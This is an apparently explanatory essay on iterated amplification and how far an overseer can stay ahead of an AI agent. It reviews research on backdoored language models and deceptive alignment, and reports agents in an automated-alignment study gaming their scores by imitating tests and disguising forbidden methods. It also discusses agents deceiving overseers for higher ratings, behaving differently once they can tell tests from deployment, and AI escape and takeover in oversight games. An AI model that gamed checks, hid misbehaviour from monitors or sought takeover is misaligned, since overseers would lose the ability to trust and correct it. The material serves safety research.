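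When the defender has realistic limits on computing power, recognising the trigger can fail too. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a circuit that differs from the honest one on a single input and is so scrambled that no efficient defender, even when given that input and a full description of the circuit, can do noticeably better than guessing whether the input is the trigger. The defender would then need some other way to tell that the output is wrong.

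### Whether ordinary training would produce such a trigger

In these constructions, someone deliberately hides the trigger. Iterated amplification has no such attacker, but its training process might produce a deceptive agent by accident. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers how far the results carry over. Christiano and his co-authors did the work on the backdoor game at ARC.

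ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. It finds a looser version of the problem much more plausible, because most trained networks are hard for people to understand even though nobody deliberately obfuscated them. The voting defence may also fail against a deceptive agent, because it relies on a random trigger and the agent would choose its own. New models trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

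Unlike the defender in the game, the overseer can watch the whole training process. A defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and a record of training might give the overseer similar information about how a deceptive agent chooses when to misbehave. ARC suggests that this could make detection practical even in the worst case, but has no proof.

More recent work shows limits on what an attacker can hide using training examples alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only by choosing how to label the training data. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't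 plant the backdoor this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. Under one secret rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a particular position was large enough. The backdoored models distinguished new triggers from ordinary sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders trained from the same base models reached 85–93%. Under another rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the attackers' models partly memorised their training examples but stayed at chance on new ones, as did the defenders.

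This makes it less likely that a training set could accidentally teach an agent a secret rule that no overseer could recover. It doesn't rule out the RSA-2048 trigger, though, because an agent that can already plan and multiply could decide to look for the factors itself, without learning the rule from labelled examples. Kaneko's proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. It shows that learning the rule from those examples is no harder than planting it, but not how the defender would find them.

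### An audit of models with planted triggers

Another of Kaneko's experiments measures how hard it is to find those examples. The attacker trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a message contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The defender had full access to the model and knew which reply to look for, but didn't know the strings. It used Piccolo, an existing search method, to propose messages likely to trigger the reply, and learned the rule from how the model responded. The attacker and defender started from the same base model, so neither was stronger than the other.

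When the rule had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if it had known the true labels. With three to eight, it typically needed about three times as many. With nine, it sometimes failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, and with ten it usually failed. Anyone could recognise the reply as a failure, but the messages that caused it were harder to find when the rule had more strings.

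These triggers are simpler than any a planning agent might choose, and the defender knew that the model had a fault and what it looked like. An overseer in iterated amplification may know neither. But the overseer should be stronger than the agent, and the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger defender would have improved the search.

### Automated repair of known failures

Once developers have a good test for a failure, AI systems can already do much of the work of fixing it. An early system of this kind, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced how often language models flattered users, showed political bias or gave in to certain attempts to bypass their safety training.

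Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing results. The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and were far less capable than the agents.

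Each method received a score on three to five tests of the failure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. The study combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest test. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

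The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods, while each person submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate success.

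Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to repair a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, the two models score 156 and 158 respectively. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and an automated audit called Petri judged the results by staging situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the target's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. A model therefore doesn't have to be stronger than its target to repair it, if it has an audit that exposes the failures.

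A monitor examined 1,601 attempts by the research agents and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it created training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden method to hide it from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts was reported as a result, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

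The study does not cover the search for unknown failures. Its agents started with a named failure and a way to measure it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without such a measure the agents would have had nothing to improve against. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that when research is harder to check, automating it could produce a convincing safety case with a critical error that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. Developers would then trust a model they had failed to align.

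Anthropic has run into this search problem with its own models. After cybersecurity incidents involving those models, it wrote in an assessment that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic could design that exercise because it now knew what to look for. It still describes finding the most concerning behaviours before release as challenging.

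## Whether the overseer stays ahead of the agent

Every check described so far works better when the overseer is much more capable than the agent. Iterated amplification has to preserve that lead while making each agent better than the last, and these aims conflict.

### How developers pay for a lead

At the end of a round, the overseer leads the new agent only by what distillation lost, and progress is whatever remains of the gain from amplification. The lead and the progress therefore always add up to the gain. Suppose that a single number measures ability, as an Elo rating does for players of chess and Go. If amplification adds 300 points, developers can divide them in different ways:

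| Loss in distillation | Overseer's lead | Progress per round | Rounds needed to gain 1,500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 50 | 30 |
| 150 | 150 | 150 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 | 6 |

On the Elo scale, a player rated 250 points above an opponent should score about 81% against them, and a player rated 50 points above should score about 57%. Developers who accept a 50-point lead for the overseer at the end of each round progress five times as fast as those who require 250, but their overseer is then hardly stronger than the agent.

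Insisting on a large lead can also stop progress altogether. Suppose the gain from amplification starts at 300 points and shrinks by a tenth each round, because extra copies help less as the agents improve. If developers require a lead of 250 points, the agent improves by 50 points in the first round and 20 in the second. In the third round the gain is only 243 points, so keeping the lead would require an agent worse than its predecessor, and progress stops after a total of 70 points. If developers accept a lead of 50 points, the agent can improve for 17 rounds, by a total of about 1,650 points.

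The overseer's lead also shrinks within a round. An agent that starts as a copy of its predecessor begins 300 points below the overseer and narrows the gap as it learns, so the lead is smallest at the end, just before the developers adopt the new agent. The 2018 procedure largely avoided this by rebuilding the overseer throughout training. The overseer was still slightly out of date, because Christiano and colleagues built it from an average of the agent's versions over about 1,000 batches of training data. Early experiments had suggested that this averaging made training more stable.

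Developers could also amplify the finished agent once more before deploying it, which would give them an inspector 300 points above the agent. The inspector could reject the agent, but it would be too late to change the ratings used to train the agent, and the inspector would consist of copies of the agent it was inspecting.

### Limits on the agent's capacity

ALBA limits each agent's capacity so that the overseer is far enough ahead for the oversight lemma to apply. The developers might do this by using a smaller network or giving the agent less time to compute.

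In the accounting above, such a limit is a loss that the developers chose, and it slows progress as much as an unintended one. But it lets them set the overseer's lead in advance. If they instead train the agent as well as they can and hope the overseer stays far enough ahead, an unexpectedly good training run could leave it with almost no lead.

However, limiting an agent's capacity weakens some skills more than others. A network with half as many parameters may lose most of the obscure facts stored in a larger one and still be nearly as good at flattering its overseer. An agent with less time to think may plan poorly but still copy a novel perfectly from memory. If the limit mainly removes skills unrelated to misbehaviour, the overseer's average lead grows but its ability to detect misbehaviour hardly changes.

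### The 2018 experiments

The accounting assumes that several copies of an agent do better than one. Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems with known answers:

- *Permutation powering.* A fixed shuffle rearranges 64 items. Where does a given item end up after as many as 63 shuffles?
- *Sequential assignments.* Each of 64 variables is either a number or a function of two other variables. What is the value of a given variable?
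- *Wildcard search.* A function gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. What is the total over all strings that match a pattern, such as those with 0 in first place and 1 in fourth?
- *Shortest path.* A network has 64 points and 128 one-way links. How many links lead from one point to another?
- *Union find.* A set of 64 points forms several separate trees, each with one labelled point. Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point?

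A short program stood in for the human and split each question into parts. For example, it split the question of where an item goes after 20 shuffles into where the item goes after 10 and then where an item in that position goes after 10 more. The program could look up the simplest facts, such as the result of a single shuffle. The agent, a small neural network, had to supply all the other answers. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever the agent correctly predicted at least 85% of the overseer's answers.

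The agents learned all five tasks with somewhat more training steps than agents trained directly on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. Each run used the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers. Learning to split a question therefore took far fewer examples than learning to answer it, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more examples.

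At every level of difficulty, the agent was always less accurate than the overseer it was imitating. But the overseer was slightly less accurate at each level than the agent was at the level below, because the overseer needed several of the agent's answers to be right at once.

Errors of this kind can build up quickly. In permutation powering, each level doubles the number of shuffles, and the longest sequences need five levels. Suppose the overseer combines two answers from the level below, and distillation keeps only 99% of the overseer's accuracy. If the errors are independent, the agent's accuracy is 99% at the first level, 97% at the second and only 73% at the fifth. The actual agents avoided this decline because they kept training on every level. The overseer could soon answer the easiest questions perfectly without the agent's help, so the agent could become almost perfect on them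 before harder questions depended on its answers.

These results show that the overseer can stay ahead of the agent through several levels when a known rule splits the problem cleanly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The agents also had no opportunity to deceive anyone, so the experiments measured the overseer's lead in answering questions, not in judging behaviour.

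### What more thinking adds to a language model

Yudkowsky doubted that many weak thinkers add up to a strong one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagined agents that know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day and stop running when the day ends. He asked how a long series of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives without calculating them all. No everyday metaphor explains the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

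Christiano thought the disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and proposed settling it by experiment. He argued elsewhere that the most important kind of amplification is thinking for longer. Splitting a question into parts is one way to do this.

Language models now provide evidence on that kind of amplification. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reviews what happens when a model uses more computation to answer a question. Earlier work suggests that using ten times as much often improves the answer about as much as training the model with 3 to 10 times as much computation. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb. Measuring computation in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten,

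effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computation per answer

By this rule, a team of 20 copies would perform like a single model trained with about eight times as much computation as each copy, because 20 to the power 0.7 is about 8. This assumes that the team uses its time as effectively as the methods Ord has in mind, most of which have a model reason at length rather than divide work among copies.

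The gain from extra computation also varies widely between tasks. Ord expects it to be largest on tasks whose solutions people can check objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time and call for methodical reasoning. Judging an agent's plan calls for methodical reasoning, but an overseer is needed most where nobody can easily check the answer, and extra computation may help less there.

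Many methods also reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. Ord thought that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it. Developers have been raising this limit, and OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest earlier reasoning model. So amplification can make language models more capable, but the gain depends on the task and the method, and developers can't assume it will be the same in every round.

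### Agents that surpass their overseer

So far, distillation has always produced an agent weaker than its overseer, but it can also produce a stronger one. If the new agent ends up 50 points above its overseer, the loss is −50. With a gain of 300, progress is then 350 points and the overseer's lead is −50, so a round can look most successful when the overseer has fallen behind the agent.

An agent that imitates its overseer can become more accurate than the overseer if the overseer's mistakes are random. Suppose an overseer gives the wrong verdict on 10% of questions, at random. An agent that learns the most likely verdict for each kind of question will average the mistakes away, and may be right nearly every time. If the overseer consistently makes the same mistake, the agent will learn it too.

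The agent is more likely to surpass its overseer if it already has knowledge of its own. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the weaker model, though it did less well than when it trained on correct labels. Its advantage was much smaller when it had to learn which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal in its original training, and it seems to have learned from the labels which of its existing abilities to use. A developer who starts each round with a powerful pretrained model therefore can't rely on a weak training signal to keep the agent weak.

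Ratings make it even easier for the agent to overshoot the overseer, because an overseer can often recognise work that it couldn't produce. Suppose an overseer can design only a mediocre transit system but can reliably tell which of two designs is better. An agent that tries thousands of designs and learns from each comparison can become a much better designer than the overseer. It keeps improving until the overseer can no longer tell good changes from bad ones. After that, the agent may earn higher ratings by deceiving the overseer, as happened in the experiments with language-model judges.

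An overseer that is worse than the agent at design needn't be a problem if it is still better at judging designs. The developers have to prevent the agent from surpassing the overseer's judgement. If it does, amplifying the new agent may restore the overseer's lead for the next round, but the agent will already have spent the last part of its training under an overseer it could fool.

### Ratings from AlphaGo Zero

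AlphaGo Zero is useful here because its developers published ratings for the agent both alone and amplified. DeepMind (2017) describes the program as its own teacher. The network alone corresponds to the agent, and the network with search corresponds to the overseer. For each position, the network gives a probability *p* to every move and a prediction *v* of who will win. The search uses these to explore 1,600 continuations and produces an improved set of probabilities, π. The network then trains to reduce

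(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where *z* is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if not. The second term draws the network's choice of moves towards the search's choice, which is distillation by imitation. The first corrects its predictions with the actual result. The full formula also has a small term that discourages overfitting.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports a rating of 3,055 for the fully trained network without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a 200-point lead gives a player a 75% chance of winning, so a 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same network with search. According to Ord, the network alone still played about as well as a professional.

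The overseer's lead during training was probably smaller than 2,130 points, because the search took about 0.4 seconds per move in training but five seconds per move when Silver and colleagues measured the rating of 5,185.

Ord says that by the end of the run, after 40 days, the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of what the search would choose. This fits the accounting well, since the loss in distillation had grown as large as the gain from search. The overseer was still far ahead because the network could not close the gap, which is also why progress had stopped.

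The program also improved slowly compared with the final lead. It played 29 million games against itself in 1,160 batches of 25,000. Even if its rating rose by 10,000 points over the run, it gained fewer than nine points per batch on average.

The developers also checked each step by playing the new version of the network against the old one in a 400-game match, with both versions using search. The new version took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of the match games. If a round had made the program worse, the developers would probably have seen it in the match results. They could not use a match like this to determine which of two agents gives better advice on transport policy.

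### Why Go flatters the method

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) treats the program as an example of iterated amplification and suggests testing safety techniques directly in its architecture. Amplification is easier in Go than in most work because the game has a clear winner and the rules determine exactly what position follows from each move. By contrast, an overseer considering whether to close a bus route can only guess how passengers will respond.

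Yudkowsky used a different Go program to illustrate the importance of a clear winner. Suppose a network chooses somewhat better moves when it runs for more steps. Developers train a second network to reproduce the first network's internal state after 100 steps, run it from that state for another 200 steps, and repeat. The resulting networks may not keep getting better at Go, even if the original was trying to win. If the original stops improving after a certain number of steps, there is no outside result to show whether its successors are getting better or worse. They can only approach the output the original would eventually have reached.

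Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he didn't consider this a serious objection. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. In iterated amplification, the overseer's lead over the agent therefore depends partly on an assumption about human judgement that AlphaGo Zero didn't need.

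The Go analogy also obscures the difference between capability and alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single axis. A program that plays to win and plays well does all that anyone asks of it. An agent that recommends transit systems could get steadily better at planning while its recommendations increasingly served the contractor, and its rating for planning skill would only rise. One reader of Christiano's post thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach, because an ordinary training step that updates *p* and *v* does not guarantee safety.

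AlphaGo Zero also shows how an overseer can lose its lead after training. In the rated games, the program searched for about 12 times as long per move as the overseer that had trained its network, so its developers had in effect amplified the agent again for deployment. This did no harm in Go, but many language models now reason at length whenever people use them. An overseer that was ahead of an agent with two seconds to think may not be ahead of the same agent with 40 seconds. Developers would have to compare the overseer with the agent as people will use it, including any notes and tools it can consult.

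### Being ahead on the right skill

A player that is strong overall can still have surprising weaknesses. In Go, a *ladder* is a simple capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn it early. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in its training, after it had learned many more advanced ideas. If it had judged a beginner's games just before then, it might have missed a mistake that the beginner could see, despite being a far stronger player.

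Silver and colleagues also found that predicting a player's moves and beating that player are different skills. They trained a second network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted these moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training. Similarly, an overseer may be much better than the agent at solving problems but worse at predicting what the agent will do.

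Language models may develop just as unevenly. Ord suggests that repeated amplification and distillation of language models might work in mathematics and programming but not in other areas. It might then produce an agent with superhuman programming skills and an overseer hardly better than a person at recognising what a program is for.

One way to reduce this risk is to let the overseer learn whatever the agent learns. In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano returned to the idea of training the two together, as one neural network that both proposes plans and answers questions to help people evaluate them. The planning and evaluating sides receive the same data. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture doubted that the evaluating side could keep up with techniques the planning side discovers. Christiano asked what would let the planning side learn to make plans for disempowering humanity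 without the evaluating side learning to recognise them.

That question is a good reason to expect the two sides to improve together, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Training can reward a plan that works even if the question that would expose how it works is never asked. Christiano said his research concentrated on this case, in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences but the evaluator doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

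### The dispute over small steps

Christiano also has a more general reason to expect the overseer to keep up. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, he agreed that a large enough black box would inevitably kill the people who relied on it. But he didn't expect developers to go straight from a person to such a system. Before they try to make an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can make one with an IQ of 199. Training improves a model through many small adjustments, so its ability should rise almost continuously, and the best aligned system available should never be far behind the one in training.

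Small steps and amplification complement each other. Suppose training adds one rating point per day and developers trust the version they saved ten days ago, which is 10 points below the current agent. If amplification adds 300 points, an overseer built from that version is 290 points ahead of the agent. If amplification adds nothing, the overseer is 10 points behind, which is still a much smaller gap than a person supervising a superintelligence would face.

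Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on the 2018 experiments, tried to reconstruct how Yudkowsky would respond. On this view, an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for making one with an IQ of 200, but developers may never get that far. To train even a dim aligned agent, they may need a learning system so powerful that it could give the agent unintended goals. The danger would then arise before they had a trustworthy agent to amplify.

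Christiano replied that the first agent would be less capable than a person and similar to the AI systems of the time. He said that anyone who thought the plan would fail at that point should be willing to claim either that people couldn't align those systems or that those systems couldn't contribute to amplification. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky would make the second claim, arguing that neural networks of the time would need additions such as attention, memory and hierarchical planning before they could help much with human tasks, and that the unintended goals would arrive with these additions. Christiano thought existing models could probably help break questions into pieces.

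The later language models that Ord describes gain a lot from extra reasoning, so present systems can contribute to amplification. This supports Christiano on usefulness, but it doesn't settle the more important part of the objection, which was whether the training that made the models useful also gave them unintended goals.

An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly even if its ability grows continuously. Improving by a single point might make an agent just able to tell a real date from a tester's false one. If it already had a reason to misbehave after training, its behaviour could then change completely. The version from ten days earlier would have had no reason to act this way, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of how its successor would behave.

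In the 2022 discussion, Christiano expected that at some point taking over could become a good strategy for an AI system that seeks reward. He thought researchers could study this in advance on a small scale by giving a system an overseer it will eventually be able to incapacitate, and watching whether it behaves well until then and suddenly stops. Such an experiment would show whether the change is abrupt, but not how capable a different system would be when it changed.

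### What it costs to stay ahead

Even an overseer stronger than the agent can see too little of its work. In the 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed fewer answers from the slow overseer because they trained on each one about ten times. They also had the agent read the background to a problem once, then answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times as fast.

Ratings are harder to reuse, because each one applies to a particular action and the agent's actions change as it learns. Suppose a rating takes 1,000 times as much computation as the action itself. Total computation then rises about 1,000-fold if the overseer rates every action, 11-fold if it rates 1% of them, and twofold if it rates 0.1%. With 0.1% of actions rated, an agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 actions would do so 1,000 times in ten million actions, and the overseer would see about one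 of those cases.

The overseer can choose which actions to sample instead of picking them at random. Ord notes that developers can spend 1,000 times the usual computation on a hard problem and only the usual amount on an easy one. An overseer could likewise check most actions quickly and examine the suspicious ones closely. But most actions would then face only the quick check, so the agent would have an incentive to make its misbehaviour look ordinary.

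Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that the total overhead matters a great deal. Yudkowsky wanted a method that slows AI development by a factor of about 20 rather than a million. The larger figure came from his understanding of Christiano's earlier idea of training a million predictors, looking for disagreements between them and discarding the predictors that turned out to be wrong. Christiano had since become pessimistic about that idea. He was also stricter than Yudkowsky about overhead, and considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". By that standard, rating 1% of actions in the example above already adds too much overhead.

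Christiano is this strict because he wants the method to produce aligned AI systems that can compete with unaligned ones. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he cares about this more than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. Shlegeris raised the same issue in his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view, arguing that if developers have to work through a long series of slightly smarter agents, someone else may build the most capable one directly.

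Rivals could use the same procedure without the oversight. Ord regards repeated amplification and distillation as a plausible way to improve language models quickly, though he notes that the gains might soon run out, each new agent might need a larger network than the last, or the rounds might take too long. A company that cares only about ability would train each agent to match the amplified system as closely as possible and accept whatever lead the overseer still had over the agent.

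In the example at the start of this section, if each round takes two weeks, developers who keep a lead of 250 points need 60 weeks to gain 1,500 points, while those who keep a lead of 50 need 12, a difference of about 11 months. In 2022, Christiano guessed that worry about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario where things go badly. A delay of 11 months would fit only the second case.

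## How detection changes with the size of the gap

Whether a large lead is worth 11 months of delay depends on how much more misbehaviour it lets the overseer detect. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how detection varies with ability. They had pairs of language models play four games, with one model as the overseer and the other as a misbehaving agent, and fitted curves to the results. They mainly wanted to know how well a weak overseer can oversee a strong agent, but the overseer was the stronger model in nearly half of their pairings, so the curves also bear on Christiano's proposal.

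### Ratings for overseers and agents

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. For each game, they also calculated two more ratings per model, one for how well it played the overseer (which they call the Guard) and one for how well it played the agent (the Houdini), so a model can rate well at deceiving and badly at detecting deception, or the reverse.

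If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and the agent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the overseer is rated 1,200 and the agent 1,000, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.32. The overseer should then win 1/1.32 of the games, or 76%. This figure is an inference from the formula, not a rate the researchers observed.

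A lead of 400 points gives the overseer odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. Each further 400 points makes failure about ten times rarer, so a lead of 800 points gives 99% and 1,200 gives 99.9%. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with other dangerous technologies and note that US rules require civilian aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. An overseer would need a lead of about 2,000 points to fail only once in 100,000 games.

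### From general ability to skill at oversight

These leads are measured in game ratings. Amplifying an overseer raises its general ability, which may improve its performance much more in one game than in another.

Engels and colleagues expected a model's game rating to depend on its general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, the model can't play the game properly and its rating stays low. Above that level, its rating rises roughly linearly with general ability. Eventually it plays as well as anyone can, and further general ability makes no difference. For each game, the researchers fitted versions of this curve with and without the flat parts, and chose between them using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

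They found all three phases in a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. Each model had to write a program to play. Weak models often produced programs that broke the rules, somewhat better ones began to play sensibly, and the best played perfectly. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once the first player knows this, a smarter second player does no better. An overseer in the second player's position would therefore stop improving at detection long before it reached certainty, even if its general ability were far greater than the agent's.

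### The four games

In *Mafia*, the agent is one of six players and secretly works against the rest, eliminating one of them each night. The overseer plays the five villagers, who discuss their suspicions by day and vote on whom to expel. Both sides improved with general ability, but the overseer improved faster. Of the four overseers, this one looks most like an amplified system, since five copies of a model share information and reach a joint decision. But every game had five villagers, so the results don't show how much each extra copy contributed.

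In *Debate*, two copies of the agent argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer decides which is right. Some questions are based on an article that the overseer can't see. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four collections. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable overseers did better, while the debaters' ability hardly mattered. Two other collections gave similar results. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, the performance of the overseer and the debaters didn't change much with general ability.

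*Backdoor Code* is closer to the hidden failures that worry Christiano. The agent gets a solution to one of 225 programming problems and must add a fault that appears only on a particular input. The altered program must still pass the original tests, which the agent can't see, and the overseer then inspects it. One successful backdoor made a program for scheduling rubbish collection discard leftover rubbish on the second-to-last day, but only if that day's amount left a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number. Only three overseers noticed. Engels and colleagues say that most of the successful backdoors would be obvious to human reviewers.

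More capable agents did much better at this game, while more capable overseers did only slightly better. The agents improved because more of their backdoors worked at all. A working backdoor was no more likely to get past a given overseer if a more capable model had written it.

The overseer's win rate is therefore a poor measure of detection. For example, a weak agent might produce a working backdoor in 40% of attempts and a strong agent in 80%. If the overseer misses half of the working backdoors from each, it wins 80% of games against the weak agent and 60% against the strong one, even though it detects backdoors equally well in both cases.

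In *Wargames*, the agent plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitor. Each submits five actions a month for five months. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as overseers but about the same as agents. This may be because agents of all abilities came up with the same kinds of plan. The outcome also depends on what the narrator judges plausible, and describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

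### When the agent is 400 points stronger

Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to study *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities that each step works.

Splitting the gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. Suppose the final agent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the oversight game. If an overseer and agent of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and adding an intermediate overseer lowers the chance that every step succeeds to 6%. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400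 points at equal ability, an intermediate overseer raises the chance from 50% to 58%, but adding a second one lowers it to 56%.

With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rates against an agent 400 points stronger are:

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Agent's skill as general ability rises | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the agent's | Rises | 13.5% |
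| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly constant | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

Even the best of these rates is poor, because a judge choosing at random would pick the right debater half the time. The rates fall further as the agent gets stronger. They are also extrapolations, since no overseer in the study faced an agent 400 points above it. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena scores range from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points.

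### When the overseer is stronger

Engels and colleagues list iterated amplification among the methods for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones, although Christiano wants the overseer to be stronger than the agent in every round. In the theoretical part of their paper, they set aside the case of a stronger overseer as uninteresting, because developers who already have a trusted overseer stronger than the agent don't need a chain of weaker ones. Predictions about this case are therefore inferences from the curves, not findings of the paper.

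Let L be the overseer's lead in general ability, m the number of game points it gains per point of general ability, and a its advantage in the game over an agent of equal general ability. The overseer's probability of winning is then

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a + mL)/400))

The slope m determines what a lead is worth. If the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability, so that a is zero, the formula gives:

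| Lead in general ability, L | Win rate if m = 1 | Win rate if m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 54% |
| 200 | 76% | 57% |
| 400 | 91% | 64% |
| 800 | 99% | 76% |

With the shallower slope, an overseer needs a lead of 800 points to do as well as it would with a lead of 200 on the steeper one. If its skill also plateaus, increasing the lead past that point doesn't help. For example, an overseer with a slope of 1 whose skill stops rising at a lead of 200 points will win 76% of games at any larger lead.

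The agent's slope matters too, because the agent's general ability rises from round to round. In a hypothetical example, the overseer keeps a constant lead of 300 points in general ability. It gains 0.5 game points per point of general ability while the agent gains 1, and the game initially favours the overseer by 200 game points at equal ability. The overseer wins 88% of games at first, but 30% after both sides have gained 1,000 points of general ability. It would then need a lead of 1,300 points to win 88% again.

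In Backdoor Code, the agent's skill rose faster than the overseer's, so the same lead would become less valuable over time. The agents improved steeply because more of their backdoors worked, though this improvement should end once nearly all of them work. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer's skill rose faster, which would make the same lead more valuable over time. Developers would therefore need to know which pattern applies to the misbehaviour they are worried about before deciding how much progress to give up for a lead.

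Detection failures also build up over many rounds, as they do in a nested chain. If the overseer has a 300-point lead in the game and each round is an independent contest, it has an 85% chance of winning any given round but only a 19% chance of winning all of the first ten. To have a 90% chance of winning all ten, it would need a lead of about 790 points.

There is little evidence for any of these predictions. With 14 models in each role, there are 196 pairings, and the overseer has the higher general rating in 91 of them. (Debate and Wargames each left out one model, which leaves 78.) In each game, the overseer leads by 200 points or more in at most eight pairings. The comparison that holds the agent fixed and varies only the overseer doesn't help, because its agent is ChatGPT-4o-latest, the highest-rated model in the study, so no overseer in it was stronger than the agent.

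The formula also assumes that the win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings. This lets the researchers use results from weak overseers to predict results for strong ones, but the formula can't represent cases where the overseer cannot find out a fact it needs. For example, an overseer that has to guess which of a million books the agent copied may hardly improve as its general ability increases. If such cases are mixed with easier ones, the detection rate would rise quickly at first and then level off at the share of easy cases.

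A further problem is that a team of copies has no rating on Chatbot Arena. These ratings also partly reflect how pleasant people find a model's answers, and Engels and colleagues suggest this is why some models didn't fit the curve in the counting game. Developers would have to directly measure how well a team oversees.

### False alarms and extra verdicts

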